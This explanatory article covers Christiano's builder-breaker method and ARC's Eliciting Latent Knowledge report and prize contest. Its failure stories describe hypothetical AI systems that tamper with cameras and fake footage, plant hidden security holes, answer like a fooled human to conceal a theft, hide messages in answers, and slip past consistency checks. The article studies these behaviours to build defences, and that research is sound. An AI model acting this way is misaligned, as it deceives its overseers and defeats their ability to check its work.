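# Worst-case builder-breaker research in AI alignment and what its failures show about practical tractability

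## What is the builder-breaker method?

The builder-breaker method is a way of doing theoretical research on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users want. One researcher, the builder, proposes a way to train an AI system. Another, the breaker, describes a situation in which that training produces a dangerous system. If the description is coherent, the builder has to change or drop the proposal, however unlikely the situation is. Often one person takes both roles.

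*My research methodology* (Paul Christiano, 2021) describes the method step by step. The names "builder" and "breaker" come from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report published that December by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano had joined. It applies the method to the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, and shows how every proposal it covers could fail.

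### What a proposal has to achieve

In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, Christiano called a system aligned if it is trying to do what people want it to do. By this definition, a system that pursues the right goal but makes mistakes is still aligned. He worries about a world in which machines do nearly all the important thinking. He compares it to having ten bad employees for every human being, with no obvious way to take the work back from them.

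Egregious misalignment is a narrower idea, in which an AI system strategically deceives its developers and resists their attempts to correct it. Christiano focuses on it because a program that searches for ingenious ways to kill its owner looks to him like the product of an avoidable design mistake, whereas nobody expects a bridge to stand whatever happens to it. He compares such a program to a malicious file that, when unzipped, makes the computer log every keystroke and send the record to a remote server. Good code should prevent that, whatever the facts about compression turn out to be. When a commenter objected that such behaviour is the default result of optimizing for almost anything, Christiano granted that it may be the default without extensive countermeasures. But he argued that, unlike most failures, this one differs so sharply from the intended behaviour that one can hope to exclude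 it in every case.

A safety method also has to be competitive, meaning that a system trained with it costs little more, and performs little worse, than the same system trained without it. Without this condition, the problem could be solved trivially by building nothing, or nothing powerful enough to do harm. Christiano keeps the condition because he fears that safe systems would lose out economically to unsafe ones. He told Filan that other researchers worry less about this because they expect people to accept slightly slower or less capable systems to avoid destroying the world. Whether the extra cost is too high is partly an empirical question. A theoretical argument might show that the overhead has some limit without establishing whether the aligned system costs 1.01 or 101 times as much.

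A method's reliability can be judged by three standards. A *worst-case solution* is a proposal for which no one can find a plausible failure story, whatever training produces. An *average-case solution* works on most instances drawn from a stated distribution. An *empirically adequate solution* is one that experiments show to work well enough on the systems people actually build. Suppose a training method yields an honest model 999 times in 1,000, and the remaining network is strange but possible. The method could be an excellent average-case solution, and if no lab ever trains the strange network, it could also be empirically adequate. It still isn't a worst-case solution, because the breaker only has to describe that one network.

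A commenter on Christiano's essay placed the worst-case standard third among five levels of caution. The lowest, naive alignment, requires only a story about how a scheme works. Typical-case alignment requires the developer to look hard for failures and conclude that failure isn't the most likely outcome. Christiano's method requires the developer to look hard and find no plausible failure. The fourth level, "ordinary paranoia", requires ruling out every logically and physically possible failure, and the fifth, "security mindset", also requires a written argument for safety from concrete premises that are each very likely true. Christiano saw no firm line between plausible and possible failures. He thought of the written argument as a later stage, which researchers might reach after a long, unsuccessful search for a failure story.

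### How a round goes

The procedure in Christiano's essay runs roughly like this:

1. Start from an unaligned benchmark, a concrete way of training a powerful system that may well turn out to be misaligned. It fixes what a safe method has to compete with.
2. Propose an algorithm that should match the benchmark without becoming egregiously misaligned.
3. Tell a story in which the algorithm nevertheless produces a system that is egregiously misaligned or uncompetitive.
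4. Add detail to the story, and see whether it still makes sense or starts to contradict itself or known facts.
5. If the story survives, revise the algorithm or find a new one. If no new algorithm comes to mind, dig further into the story, and perhaps add an assumption about the world that excludes it.

Christiano told Filan that he usually starts a failure story by writing simple pseudocode that a neural network might be running. He then describes a simple world, with its laws of physics and its actors, in which that code performs well. He also adds an assumption about stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights during training. Often he assumes that it could find the simplest program that reaches a given training score. Next he strips the story down to the fewest parts that still lead to disaster and looks for an algorithm that handles that one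 case. He waits until afterwards to ask whether a single algorithm could handle all the cases he has collected.

In ARC's version, the builder also says which model the training should produce in the breaker's scenario, and the breaker describes a bad model that the same training could produce instead. The builder can then dispute the scenario by asking for more detail and looking for inconsistencies.

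Neither the builder nor the breaker spells out every detail. The breaker first tries to defeat a whole family of proposals at once. The builder gets more specific only if that proves difficult, and the added detail makes the breaker's job easier. Christiano and colleagues compare this to writing an informal mathematical proof whose missing steps could be filled in. When nobody can make a vague counterexample precise, they take it as a sign that they have trusted their intuitions too far.

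### Three proposals and how they broke

The essay shows the method at work on a chain of three proposals, each of them an answer to the failure before it.

**Human feedback** is the benchmark. An AI system receives camera input and controls motors. Developers train one model to predict what the cameras will show after a series of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and the developers train a second model to predict those ratings. The system then searches for plans whose videos the second model predicts will get high ratings.

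In the failure story, the predictive model comes to represent reality better than the people who rate its videos. Some plans therefore gain influence over the world in ways the model represents clearly but no human would notice. The system can use that influence to tamper with the cameras and show people convincing fake footage. Because fake footage can look better than any future the system could actually bring about, the search settles on a plan that quietly gathers resources and fakes the footage.

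Christiano then makes the story more concrete to see whether it stays plausible. Perhaps the developers want the system to design a new computing cluster. The system sets some configuration files in a way that opens security holes nobody understands, sends an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker, and corrupts the benchmarks that measure the cluster's performance. None of this contradicts anything he knows about the world. He thought failures of this kind were pretty likely eventually, though far from certain and perhaps a long way off. The method requires only a plausible story, so this one rules out human feedback as a worst-case solution regardless of how likely the failure is.

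One reader made the same story easier to picture by replacing the humans with goblins. The goblins build an AI system about as clever as a person to assemble flat-pack furniture. They reward it for the amount of finished furniture they see on video, but they lose track of objects that are out of sight. So the system switches off its cameras, drags in furniture from the office next door and switches the cameras back on. The goblins conclude that it can create furniture by magic, and they keep restocking the office next door without understanding why its furniture disappears.

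If people can't see what a plan will do, AI assistants might point it out to them. Iterated amplification is one form of this idea. A person breaks a hard question into easier ones and gives them to AI assistants. Developers then train a new system to match what the person and assistants achieve together, and that system becomes the assistant for the next round. In a related scheme, debate, AI systems argue over the right answer in front of a human judge. These schemes rely on breaking hard tasks into pieces that people or existing assistants can manage.

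The breaker replies that some knowledge can't be reached by splitting a question into simpler ones. In the interview with Filan, Christiano gives the example of the height of the Eiffel Tower, which someone has to measure or look up. A neural network learns such facts from its training data, but the trained network can't necessarily repeat the process of learning them.

The failure story in *My research methodology* builds on this. A system is trained to predict many videos, and training searches through many possible physical models for one that does this well. The winning model also predicts things off screen, such as what code is running on a computer in the room, and those predictions have economic value that nothing else can replace. The search was far more complex than anything the finished system can do when it runs, and its intermediate results were too numerous to store in the weights,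 so there is no piece of that work to give an assistant. Developers who refuse to rely on the model fall behind those who do, but those who do face the same problem as in the first story. The system may find a plan in which computers out of view eventually hack the cameras, and the assistants have no way to report it.

**Imitative generalization**, the next proposal, changes what training searches for. Christiano explains it in the interview with the image of a reference manual. Training looks for a manual that lets people predict the data, taking its contents as given, whereas ordinary training looks for a network that predicts the data itself. People with the manual could then also work out whether somebody has tampered with a camera.

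The manual has to do two things. It must look plausible to a human reader, and it must help that reader predict. Writing *z* for the manual and *D* for the data, training looks for the *z* with the highest value of

log P(*z*) + log P(*D* | *z*)

where P(*z*) is how plausible people find the manual before seeing how well it does, and P(*D* | *z*) is the probability they assign to the actual data when they use it.

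To break this, Christiano imagines a system that models the world purely in terms of things like atoms and predicts human behaviour by simulating the atoms that make up people. Its training data sits on a computer that is part of the simulated world, and the data happens to be easy to read off the simulated machine. The system can therefore predict the data perfectly without explicitly representing how atoms relate to people, diamonds or cameras.

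Any manual that predicts the data must contain the low-level facts. Suppose someone adds a chapter on how atoms make up people. The formula's second term stays the same, because the predictions were already as good as they could be, but the first term falls, because a longer list of claims is less probable than a shorter one. Training will therefore favour the manual without the chapter, from which a reader can learn where every atom is but not where the humans are.

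This story was inconsistent because no computer can simulate physics atom by atom if the simulation must include the computer itself. Under the rules, the builder wins that exchange, and Christiano felt what he called "a temporary sigh of relief."

It didn't last, because he could repair the story. A real system would have to treat some parts of the world in a rough, high-level way, but it could still use concepts at a lower level than people are used to or, more realistically, ones that are simpler than human concepts and alien to people. The chapter would then be missing for the same reason as before. He thought through the revised version, judged that it could probably happen, and went back to improving or replacing imitative generalization.

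One reader asked why the people holding the manual wouldn't notice that they couldn't predict anything they cared about, and send the system back to look for a better one. The likely answer, based on the second example, is that they could, but the proposal would still fail if every manual they can use predicts worse or is much harder to find, because it would no longer be competitive.

### The logical form

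In the comments under the essay, a reader called Nisan remarked that the method resembled a general problem-solving technique known as red-penning. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who wrote the field's *Alignment Newsletter*, answered that both are "counterexample-guided" techniques. Such techniques look for something that works in every case, and Shah put the aim of Christiano's method in that form: there exists an alignment proposal such that, for all plausible worlds, the proposal is safe in that world. In symbols, with *p* for a proposal, *w* for a world, *W* for the set of plausible worlds, and *G*(*p*, *w*) for "*p* gives an aligned and competitive system in *w*":

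∃*p* ∀*w* ∈ *W*: *G*(*p*, *w*)

The builder's proposal must succeed in every *w*, so the breaker needs only a single *w* in which *G* is false to defeat it.

A statement of this kind is awkward to search for directly, because checking even one candidate means checking every possible world. Researchers in program synthesis, the branch of computer science that generates programs automatically from a description of what they should do, have a way round this. Solar-Lezama (2012), in *Program sketching*, used it to complete programs in which the programmer supplies the outline and leaves the low-level details blank. The technique is called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. *Program Synthesis Explained*, an introductory essay, describes it as two parts working in a loop: a synthesizer that suggests a program, and a verifier that decides whether the program meets the specification. Shah's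 version of the loop goes as follows:

1. Pick any candidate *p*, and start an empty list of counterexamples.
2. Look for a *w* in which *p* fails. If there is none, stop, because *p* is a solution. Otherwise put *w* on the list.
3. Find a new *p* that succeeds in every case on the list, and return to step 2.

Each step now involves only one quantifier. Step 2 is a search for a world where a fixed proposal fails, and step 3 is a search for a proposal that works in every world on a short list.

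Course notes from the University of Washington give an example. The task is to find a number *c* such that *c* × *x* = *x* + *x* for every *x*. The list of counterexamples starts empty, so any value will do, and the synthesizer tries *c* = 0. The verifier finds that this fails at *x* = 1, where the program returns 0 instead of 2. With *x* = 1 on the list, only *c* = 2 fits. The verifier finds no counterexample to this value, so the search ends after two rounds.

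The builder corresponds to the synthesizer and the breaker to the verifier. The analogy is weakest at step 2. For a problem like the one with *c*, a computer can establish that no counterexample exists. In alignment, the verifier is a person trying to imagine a counterexample, and one may exist even if that person can't think of it.

The set *W* has no exact boundary either. Shah pointed out that the breaker always seems able to say that the designers overlooked some circumstance, the model learned a rule that works everywhere except there, and then the circumstance arose. If that story counts, every proposal fails immediately. Christiano replied that he starts from stories like this and then asks what rule the model learned, why training favoured it over the alternatives, and why it leads to disaster in this circumstance. Sometimes the added details contradict one another and he backtracks.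 He can't specify everything, because a model may have a billion parameters, so he asks for more detail a limited number of times and then concedes that the story is plausible. He sets a low bar, telling Shah that "a story is basically plausible until proven implausible." Shah liked the method but doubted that he could apply it himself, because so much depends on the intuitions of whoever is judging the stories.

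### How the game can end

Christiano hopes for a precise algorithm that nobody can break. He expects the case for its safety to rest on some convincing arguments and several years of people trying to find a failure story without success, rather than on a proof. As that point gets closer, he wrote in the comments, "the game kind of flips around", and researchers start trying to explain why no failure story could exist. He thought they should also build the algorithm, since experiments could turn up failures that no one anticipated, and that this practical work would probably outweigh the theory by orders of magnitude.

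The game can also end when researchers add an assumption about the world. If the same kind of story keeps defeating every algorithm, they may decide that alignment depends on that story being false, state that assumption explicitly, and discard the stories that violate it. Formally, they replace *W* with a smaller set and look for a proposal that works throughout it. Christiano's example is the strategy-stealing assumption, which is roughly that for any plan an unaligned AI could use to gain influence, people with aligned AI have a comparable plan that serves human interests.

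Another commenter thought alignment researchers were far too reluctant to make this move. For his own agent designs, which include safety interlocks, he assumes it is possible but very improbable that the system's predictive model will make the disastrous error of predicting that actions which destroy the interlocks will leave them intact. This assumption loosens the standard, because the worst-case rule allows researchers to dismiss a story that could not happen, such as the inconsistent physics story, but not one that is only improbable.

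The remaining possible outcome is a general account of why alignment can't be done. When Christiano has several failure stories and no new algorithms, he tries to unify the stories into one. He counts success as a second kind of victory, because it would show the fundamental difficulty and which further facts about the world any working approach would have to rely on. Christiano and colleagues describe the same outcome as a test case that defeats every algorithm they can think of and undermines their intuition that the problem ought to be solvable. The strongest version would be a single world *w* in which *G*(*p*, *w*) is false for every *p*. Finding a separate counterexample to each existing proposal establishes much less, because it doesn't rule out proposals that nobody has thought of yet.

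## How did every proposal for eliciting latent knowledge fail?

The hard part of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is getting a model to report facts that its human judges cannot check. In ARC's 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues describe nine training strategies and, for each one, a situation in which the strategy produces a model that gives plainly false answers. ARC then offered prizes for better ideas and received 197 proposals, but none solved the problem.

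### The SmartVault

The report's running example is an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond from thieves. It has a camera and many moving parts, which can work together in ways too complicated for the owner to follow, so an AI system operates them. The system's central part is the *predictor*, a model that takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show afterwards. The system then searches for actions whose forecast people would rate highly, as in Christiano's human-feedback benchmark.

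The SmartVault therefore has the same weakness as the benchmark. A complicated plan might swap the diamond for a fake or feed the camera a false picture, and the video would look fine. Extra cameras that watch one another would make this harder. Christiano and colleagues think these cameras are worth having but won't rely on them, because a clever enough plan might fool every sensor at once. The researchers also dislike having to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

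They look to the predictor instead. Suppose a robber takes the diamond and leaves behind a screen with a picture of it. To forecast correctly that the camera will go on showing a diamond, the predictor has to account for the screen in its calculations. The developers therefore add a *reporter*, a component that reads those calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Given a truthful "no", the owner could reject the plan without understanding how the trick worked.

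For a counterexample to count, the breaker has to argue that the model understood the question, gave a clearly wrong answer and knew it was wrong. This rules out most philosophical puzzles. A thief who takes the diamond and leaves a fake has clearly stolen it. Replacing a diamond's atoms one by one over many years is a borderline case, which Christiano and colleagues ignore. They have no formal definition of knowledge and judge each case individually. In the comments on *ARC's first technical report*, the announcement of the work, one of the authors added that whether the diamond stayed in the room can be perfectly clear-cut even if no human could find out.

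### Two reporters that score the same

The simplest training strategy, which serves as the baseline, is to train the reporter only on easy questions. A weak AI operates the vault, so people watching can tell exactly what happened, including any clumsy attempt to tamper with the camera. They answer questions about these episodes, and the developers train the reporter to give the same answers. The developers hope the reporter will keep answering honestly when a stronger AI carries out plans that nobody can follow. This hope is reasonable because the predictor already contains an account of what is happening, and putting that account into words might be the most natural way to get the easy questions right.

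To attack the baseline, the breaker has to say how the predictor works inside. In the main test case it reasons with a Bayes net, a diagram in which arrows connect each variable to the ones that depend on it, with probabilities attached. One variable might be whether the diamond is in the room, another the voltage on a particular wire. Write *v*₁ for the video so far, *a* for the actions, *v*₂ for the video to come and *z* for all the other variables. The predictor works out

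P(*z*, *v*₂ | *v*₁, *a*)

and outputs the part about *v*₂. The people who label the training data also reason with a Bayes net, but theirs has different variables, *h*, such as where the diamond is.

No real neural network is this tidy, but Christiano and colleagues argue that a strategy must still work in the test case under the rules, because the case is neither contradictory nor physically impossible. They also expect the messiness of real systems to make honest reporting harder, and think it would be odd if a reporter that worked on real predictors failed on this simple one. The counterexample doesn't depend on that expectation, which is a judgement.

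Two reporters could emerge from training in this test case:

- The *direct translator* reads *z* and converts it into *h*. If the predictor has a variable for what is at every point in space, the translator finds the point that contains the diamond and checks whether it lies inside the vault, in a robber's bag or abroad.
- The *human simulator* ignores *z*. It takes *v*₁, *a* and the forecast *v*₂, and works out what a person would believe about *h* after seeing them.

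When a robber puts up a convincing screen, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there.

Training can't distinguish the two reporters because it depends only on their answers. In each training example the human knows what happened, so the truth matches what the human believes. Both reporters therefore always give the labelled answer, and their total error is the same by any measure. They differ only where a person would be fooled, and the training set has no such examples because nobody could have labelled them correctly. The breaker only needs to show that nothing in the strategy prevents training from finding the human simulator, and Christiano and colleagues don't claim that it would.

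Labelling mistakes favour the human simulator, because it reproduces them and the direct translator doesn't. The report still mostly assumes perfect labels, on the grounds that a strategy that favoured the direct translator on perfect data would still work with a few errors. For instance, if the reporter needed only 10,000 examples, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 would be tolerable.

In a related formal result, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that a training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents cannot produce an honest one with certainty, even when every evaluation during training is correct. The proof assumes that the developers and the agent agree on what variables the world contains, so the difficulty doesn't come only from alien concepts. But the theorem doesn't rule out a strategy that usually produces an honest agent, or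 one that can favor honest agents over other capable ones.

### Better training data

The obvious remedy for equal scores is to add examples that the human simulator gets wrong. Christiano and colleagues try three ways of doing this.

In one proposal, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching and then supplies the labels. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could find by looking. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42, and exploits flaw 9. A watcher checks flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong and concludes that nobody touched the camera. A reporter that simulates the watcher now wrongly answers that the camera is untouched, while the direct translator answers correctly.

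The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all 100 flaws. The operator's plan was based on human knowledge, so a careful enough human could recognize it. This reporter therefore gets the label right whenever the direct translator does. The reporter fails later, when the vault's AI uses something no human knows. The report's example is an attack that corrupts a computer's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors, under conditions that look innocuous to people.

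AI assistants could try to close that gap by teaching people what they don't know. Christiano and colleagues assume, in the builder's favor, that debate and iterated amplification work and produce assistants that do science and describe the results honestly. An operator with such help could stage far more sophisticated break-ins, so simulating an ordinary person would no longer be enough to get the labels right.

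The breaker answers that gradient descent, which produced the predictor, might acquire some knowledge with much less computation than any process people can follow. For example, a stronger successor to AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might well take less computation to train than a system that could explain why a given protein folds as it does. But the safety method has to be competitive, so the assistants can use only a little more computation than the predictor did. If they reach that limit before they have taught people everything the predictor knows, a reporter can simulate the best-informed humans possible within the limit and still score perfectly. This counterexample depends on gradient descent having such an advantage, which nobody has established. Christiano and colleagues call the claim plausible, and concede that a builder could overturn it with a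 good argument that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can.

The remaining data strategy uses imitative generalization, which searches for a manual that helps people predict. Here the manual is a set of changes to the human Bayes net, chosen so that people who adopt them predict the video as well as possible. In the best case, this gives humans whatever knowledge gradient descent could have found with the same compute, and the human operator can then label cases they could not label before.

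Having people adopt the best Bayes net for forecasting video fails for the same reason as in Christiano's essay. The report calls the obstacle *ontology mismatch*, a difference between the concepts a model uses to represent the world and the ones humans use. The best net may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber", so people who adopt it can't say whether the diamond is in the room.

Christiano and colleagues find the essay's picture of a model that represents the world as atoms useful but unlikely. The model could also work at a higher level than people do, forecasting events from strange principles of sociology without reference to what any individual believes. They worry most about a messy model that fits neither description. They point out that researchers looking inside large language models recognize some structures but also find a lot they don't recognize.

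"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" doesn't treat this as a dead end. If aliens who were simulating our universe gave us the code, a computer to run it on and a way to watch ourselves in the simulation, we might match its parts to familiar things within a few years, even if working out the rules of our universe from scratch would have taken tens of thousands. The right match might be obvious once we had it. But nobody could write down how people would recognize the right match for any Bayes net they might receive. Without that, developers still have a model that predicts well and no safe way to train a reporter for it.

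### Penalties that should favour the direct translator

The other five strategies accept that both reporters may answer every training question correctly, and try to separate them by how they arrive at their answers. Training minimizes

*L*(*r*) + λ*R*(*r*)

where *L*(*r*) is reporter *r*'s error on the training questions, *R*(*r*) is a penalty for some unwanted feature of its inner workings, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Since *L* is the same for both reporters, training will favour whichever has the smaller *R*. The builder needs a penalty that is always smaller for the direct translator.

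Penalizing **complexity** may not favor the direct translator over the human simulator. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think about the world, whereas the translator only needs to define each human concept in terms of the predictor's internals. But the length of those definitions depends on the predictor and has no obvious limit.

To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose the human simulator takes 1,000 units to describe, whatever the predictor looks like. The direct translator handles 20 human concepts, and defining each one takes one unit for every variable the predictor uses to represent it. The builder might also train a reporter for a single question that involves only one concept. This would not shorten the human simulator's description, because answering even one question requires its full model of human thinking.

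| Predictor variables per concept | Translator, 20 concepts | Translator, 1 concept | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 200,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

With a small predictor, the penalty works as intended. Above 50 variables per concept, the human simulator incurs a smaller penalty than the full translator, so the penalty pushes training towards the wrong reporter. Restricting the reporter to one question raises this threshold to 1,000 variables but doesn't prevent the switch.

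Christiano and colleagues make a similar argument in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. Their imaginary humans see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block and think in terms of a few kinds of object, such as a five-cell object that moves diagonally. The direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells for every object, so its description grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. The human simulator stores how the objects behave, and that description grows more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the human simulator can be simpler.

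Penalizing **computation time** looks vulnerable to the same objection. If the predictor's Bayes net has 10¹³ variables, looking up an answer may mean consulting a large share of them. But the direct translator can reuse what the predictor has already inferred about what is happening, whereas the human simulator has to run its own inference in the human Bayes net. That advantage might also grow with the size of the predictor.

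The breaker therefore has to assume that the human simulator's reasoning is fairly easy on the training questions. It can't always be easy, because some problems, such as encrypted messages, are practically impossible to work out. But a message like that would probably stump the direct translator too, so it wouldn't favor either reporter. The builder needs questions that are hard to answer by simulating a person but easy for something that knows what really happened. Nobody knew how to produce them, but Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out a way to do it. They wrote that this counterexample "offers much more hope" than the earlier ones, and left the approach open for further research. Even if the reporter that used the least computation only had to do some direct translation along the way, they thought it might be possible to extract that part and use it.

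Another proposal is to penalize **dependence on downstream variables**. The predictor works out events before it computes the video they cause. A direct translator needs only the events, but a human simulator needs the video, so the developers penalize the reporter for all the computation behind whatever it reads. Suppose a robber steals the diamond behind a fake screen and the screen rips hours later. The direct translator can answer once the predictor has computed the theft, but the human simulator has to wait for the rip, because the rip affects what the viewer will end up believing.

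In the counterexample, the robber hacks the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is hacked, the viewer is certain to think the diamond is safe, though it's still uncertain whether it will be stolen. A reporter can then save computation by answering that the diamond is safe as soon as it establishes either that this is true or that the viewer will believe it. If this shortcut ever helps during training, training may produce a reporter that uses it, and that reporter will say the diamond is safe even when a hacked camera is hiding its theft.

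**Working with many predictors** is another possible sign of a human simulator. The direct translator is specific to one predictor. It might test for a diamond by checking whether that predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, which would be meaningless in any other predictor. The human simulator needs only the video, so it would work with any predictor that represents videos in the same way. The proposal penalizes a reporter according to the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with.

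A bad reporter can escape this penalty by containing a description of the predictor it expects to find. Before answering, it quickly spot-checks the actual predictor against that description and gives nonsense answers if it finds a difference. It then works with only one predictor but in other respects behaves like the human simulator. The builder could hope that the description would make the reporter too complex, but even a huge predictor can have a short description, just as a few laws of physics govern an enormous number of atoms. However, a good predictor of the real world must also describe the starting conditions, including the people in the room and everything it knows about their psychology, which makes the description long. Christiano and colleagues doubted that this rescues the strategy but said the question wasn't completely settled.

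**Inconsistency** is the last target. The human simulator gives the most believable account of each situation separately, and these accounts may be inconsistent with one another. In the report's example, the vault normally has a 1% chance of stopping a robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that all looks well. Suppose its plan involves reading one memory location repeatedly. In the predictor's model, this raises the chance of tampering to 49%, so it forecasts about a 50% chance that the diamond will look safe. A person sees no significance in the memory reads and still puts the chance of tampering at 1%.

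When the diamond looks safe, the human simulator therefore has two explanations that seem equally good, successful defence and tampering. Across such plans, it reports each about 25% of the time but almost never reports both, because either one is enough to explain the video. The direct translator reports tampering 49% of the time and successful defence 1% of the time, and reporting one doesn't make it less likely to report the other. If reports of two events tend to exclude each other without explanation, that is a sign of human simulation, and the developers could penalize this pattern.

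Some theory supports the hope that checks of this kind could work. In computational complexity, a checker who questions two parties unable to communicate can verify far harder claims than one who questions a single party, because the two must give consistent answers without knowing what the other was asked. A reporter that faces randomly chosen comparisons across situations is in a similar position, and honesty might be the easiest way to stay consistent.

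To defeat a consistency check, the breaker describes a reporter that starts with the human simulator's answers and adjusts them to hide the suspicious patterns. The reporter has to identify where people's expectations are wrong, which would ordinarily require running the whole predictor several times, but it could use a model of intermediate size instead. If the predictor is 10¹² times as large as the human Bayes net, a model twice the size of the human one might find enough of the errors with trivial computation. Christiano and colleagues called this argument "very far from watertight" and thought it quite possible that some consistency check would give the direct translator a large advantage.

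*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* says in an appendix that existing approaches "just unambiguously fail", but that remark is about the meaning of knowledge. The report considers it clear that the model knew better than it said in every counterexample. The remark does not address whether each counterexample could actually arise, and the report leaves a real possibility that a builder could succeed with proposals based on computation time or inconsistency.

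### The 2022 prize

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited anyone to submit proposals. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered at least $5,000 for a proposal that handled every counterexample published so far, even if it didn't solve the problem. The breaker would then need a new counterexample to defeat it. The top prize of $50,000 was for an idea that ARC hadn't considered and that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break.

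ARC had already dealt with several suggestions from other researchers. Most were about catching the AI in the act, and the Alignment Research Center, in *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, gave a way for each to go wrong:

- Developers could hide extra sensors from the predictor and show their readings to the human judges. But a reporter could work out where the sensors are and simulate a person who sees those readings too.
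- They could ask the model what a sensor would have shown if they had built it. The model has only ever learned about real sensors, and may treat the question as evidence that something odd is going on.
- They could ask another AI to design an experiment that exposes tampering. The experiment might itself do the tampering, in which case it would "expose" a problem in a perfectly normal vault.
- They could look for plans that resemble visible tampering. An AI might defeat the comparison by committing in advance to a digital fingerprint of its next 50,000 actions and cutting its own power if it deviates. Changing one action would then lead to no tampering at all, so no similar plan would give it away.

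One repair to the experiments is to call a situation suspicious if a short series of actions can reveal a problem. ARC replied with an example in which tampering for 10*N* + 100 steps takes *N* steps to undo. A simple attempt with *N* = 10 takes 200 steps and can be undone in 10, so it looks suspicious. With *N* = 300, undoing the tampering takes 300 steps, which is longer than carrying out the simple attempt from scratch, so more thorough tampering would look less suspicious. ARC claimed only that such failures were possible and did not try to estimate how likely they were.

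In the first of the contest's two stages, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and paid out $70,000, including $20,000 to Sam Marks, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. Nobody received the $50,000 prize, but ARC's *ELK prize results* gives final figures of 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000.

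By far the most common winning idea was to make the reporter useful to another AI. A second model would use the reporter's answers for a task such as reconstructing the predictor's internal state, and the reporter would be rewarded more when the second model did well. Honest answers should help the second model. But a reporter can also hide information in its choice of words, or in prearranged answers to questions whose truth people can't check. Entrants responded by restricting the reporter to short answers and requiring those answers to be consistent. To break these improved versions, the breaker had to assume that the consistency requirement still left some facts unconstrained, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon, so the reporter could encode a message in its answers about them. ARC considered this a substantial extra assumption, so it gave the improved versions prizes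 and the simpler ones honourable mentions.

Marks's winning idea was to require continuity. Suppose a robber puts up the fake screen in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames of video. The direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts. The human simulator's answers change abruptly, because the ninth was visible and the tenth wasn't. Developers could therefore penalize a reporter whose answers jump when the predictor's state barely changes. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding the word "not" barely alters a sentence but greatly changes its meaning, so the direct translator's answers would jump too.

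Several winners proposed that the reporter read as little of the predictor as possible. If the reporter could choose what to read, the idea failed again on the counterexample of a careful robber who hacks the camera first. If the developers fixed in advance what it could read, an honest reporter would be unable to answer when the predictor stored facts in unpredictable places.

Others proposed compressing the predictor's state until it could still be used to answer questions but no longer to work out what a person would see. The breaker replied that the most efficient compression might be a summary of what a person would believe. ARC wasn't sure that anyone could compute such a summary, and agreed that the proposal seemed to make a bad reporter's task harder.

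One entry used the reporter to pose hypothetical questions. Developers would find the smallest change to the predictor's state that altered one of the reporter's answers, rerun the predictor's later calculations, and check whether the other answers still made sense. A bad reporter could pass this test by monitoring one spot in the predictor. From any change there, it could identify the hypothetical question and make up the answers a person would expect.

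Other winners proposed training a series of reporters alongside a series of slowly improving predictors. The early predictors would be simple enough that honesty would be the easy option for the reporter, and each later reporter would need only a small update. ARC noted that this resembles an optimistic view common among machine-learning researchers, that a model which starts out honest will stay honest. The plan fails if the predictor acquires a fundamentally new way of modelling the world. The reporter then needs a new translation, and adding a human simulator for the new part may be easier than learning one.

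One proposal outside the main winning groups was to train the reporter on a series of better and better human judges in the hope that it would extrapolate to the truth. The reporter might instead learn to imitate a judge slightly better than any in the training data, who could still be fooled. Another such proposal was to reward answers that help a person predict the rest of the video. The human simulator does very well at that, because it describes a world that works as the person expects.

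ARC did not present any entry as a solution. It described families of proposals that covered about 90% of the submissions, and gave a counterexample for each family. A later reviewer of the report's announcement wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, ELK was still an open problem.

### A few assumptions behind most of the defeats

The failures were less varied than the number of proposals suggests. The Alignment Research Center stated in its prize rules that all its existing counterexamples involved an ontology mismatch, and it listed nine features that made the problem hard. Several of them are aspects of one assumption, that translating from the predictor is harder than simulating a person, by as wide a margin as the breaker likes. Others concern timing, the predictor's short description, and tampering that leaves no trace people could ever find. Anyone submitting a new proposal had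 to make it work in a world with all nine features, or show that some of them were impossible or couldn't occur together.

The baseline and the first two data strategies lost to successively better-informed versions of the same human simulator. Most of the penalties and contest entries fall into four groups:

| What the breaker assumes | Penalties in the report | Ideas in the contest |
|---|---|---|
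| Simulating a person is cheaper than translating | Complexity, computation time | Series of reporters, better judges |
| The person's belief becomes clear before the truth does | Downstream variables | Reading less of the predictor |
| The predictor's knowledge has no convenient layout | None | Continuity, reading fixed parts |
| A bad reporter meets the objective in an unintended way | Many predictors, inconsistency | Usefulness to another AI, compression, "what if" questions |

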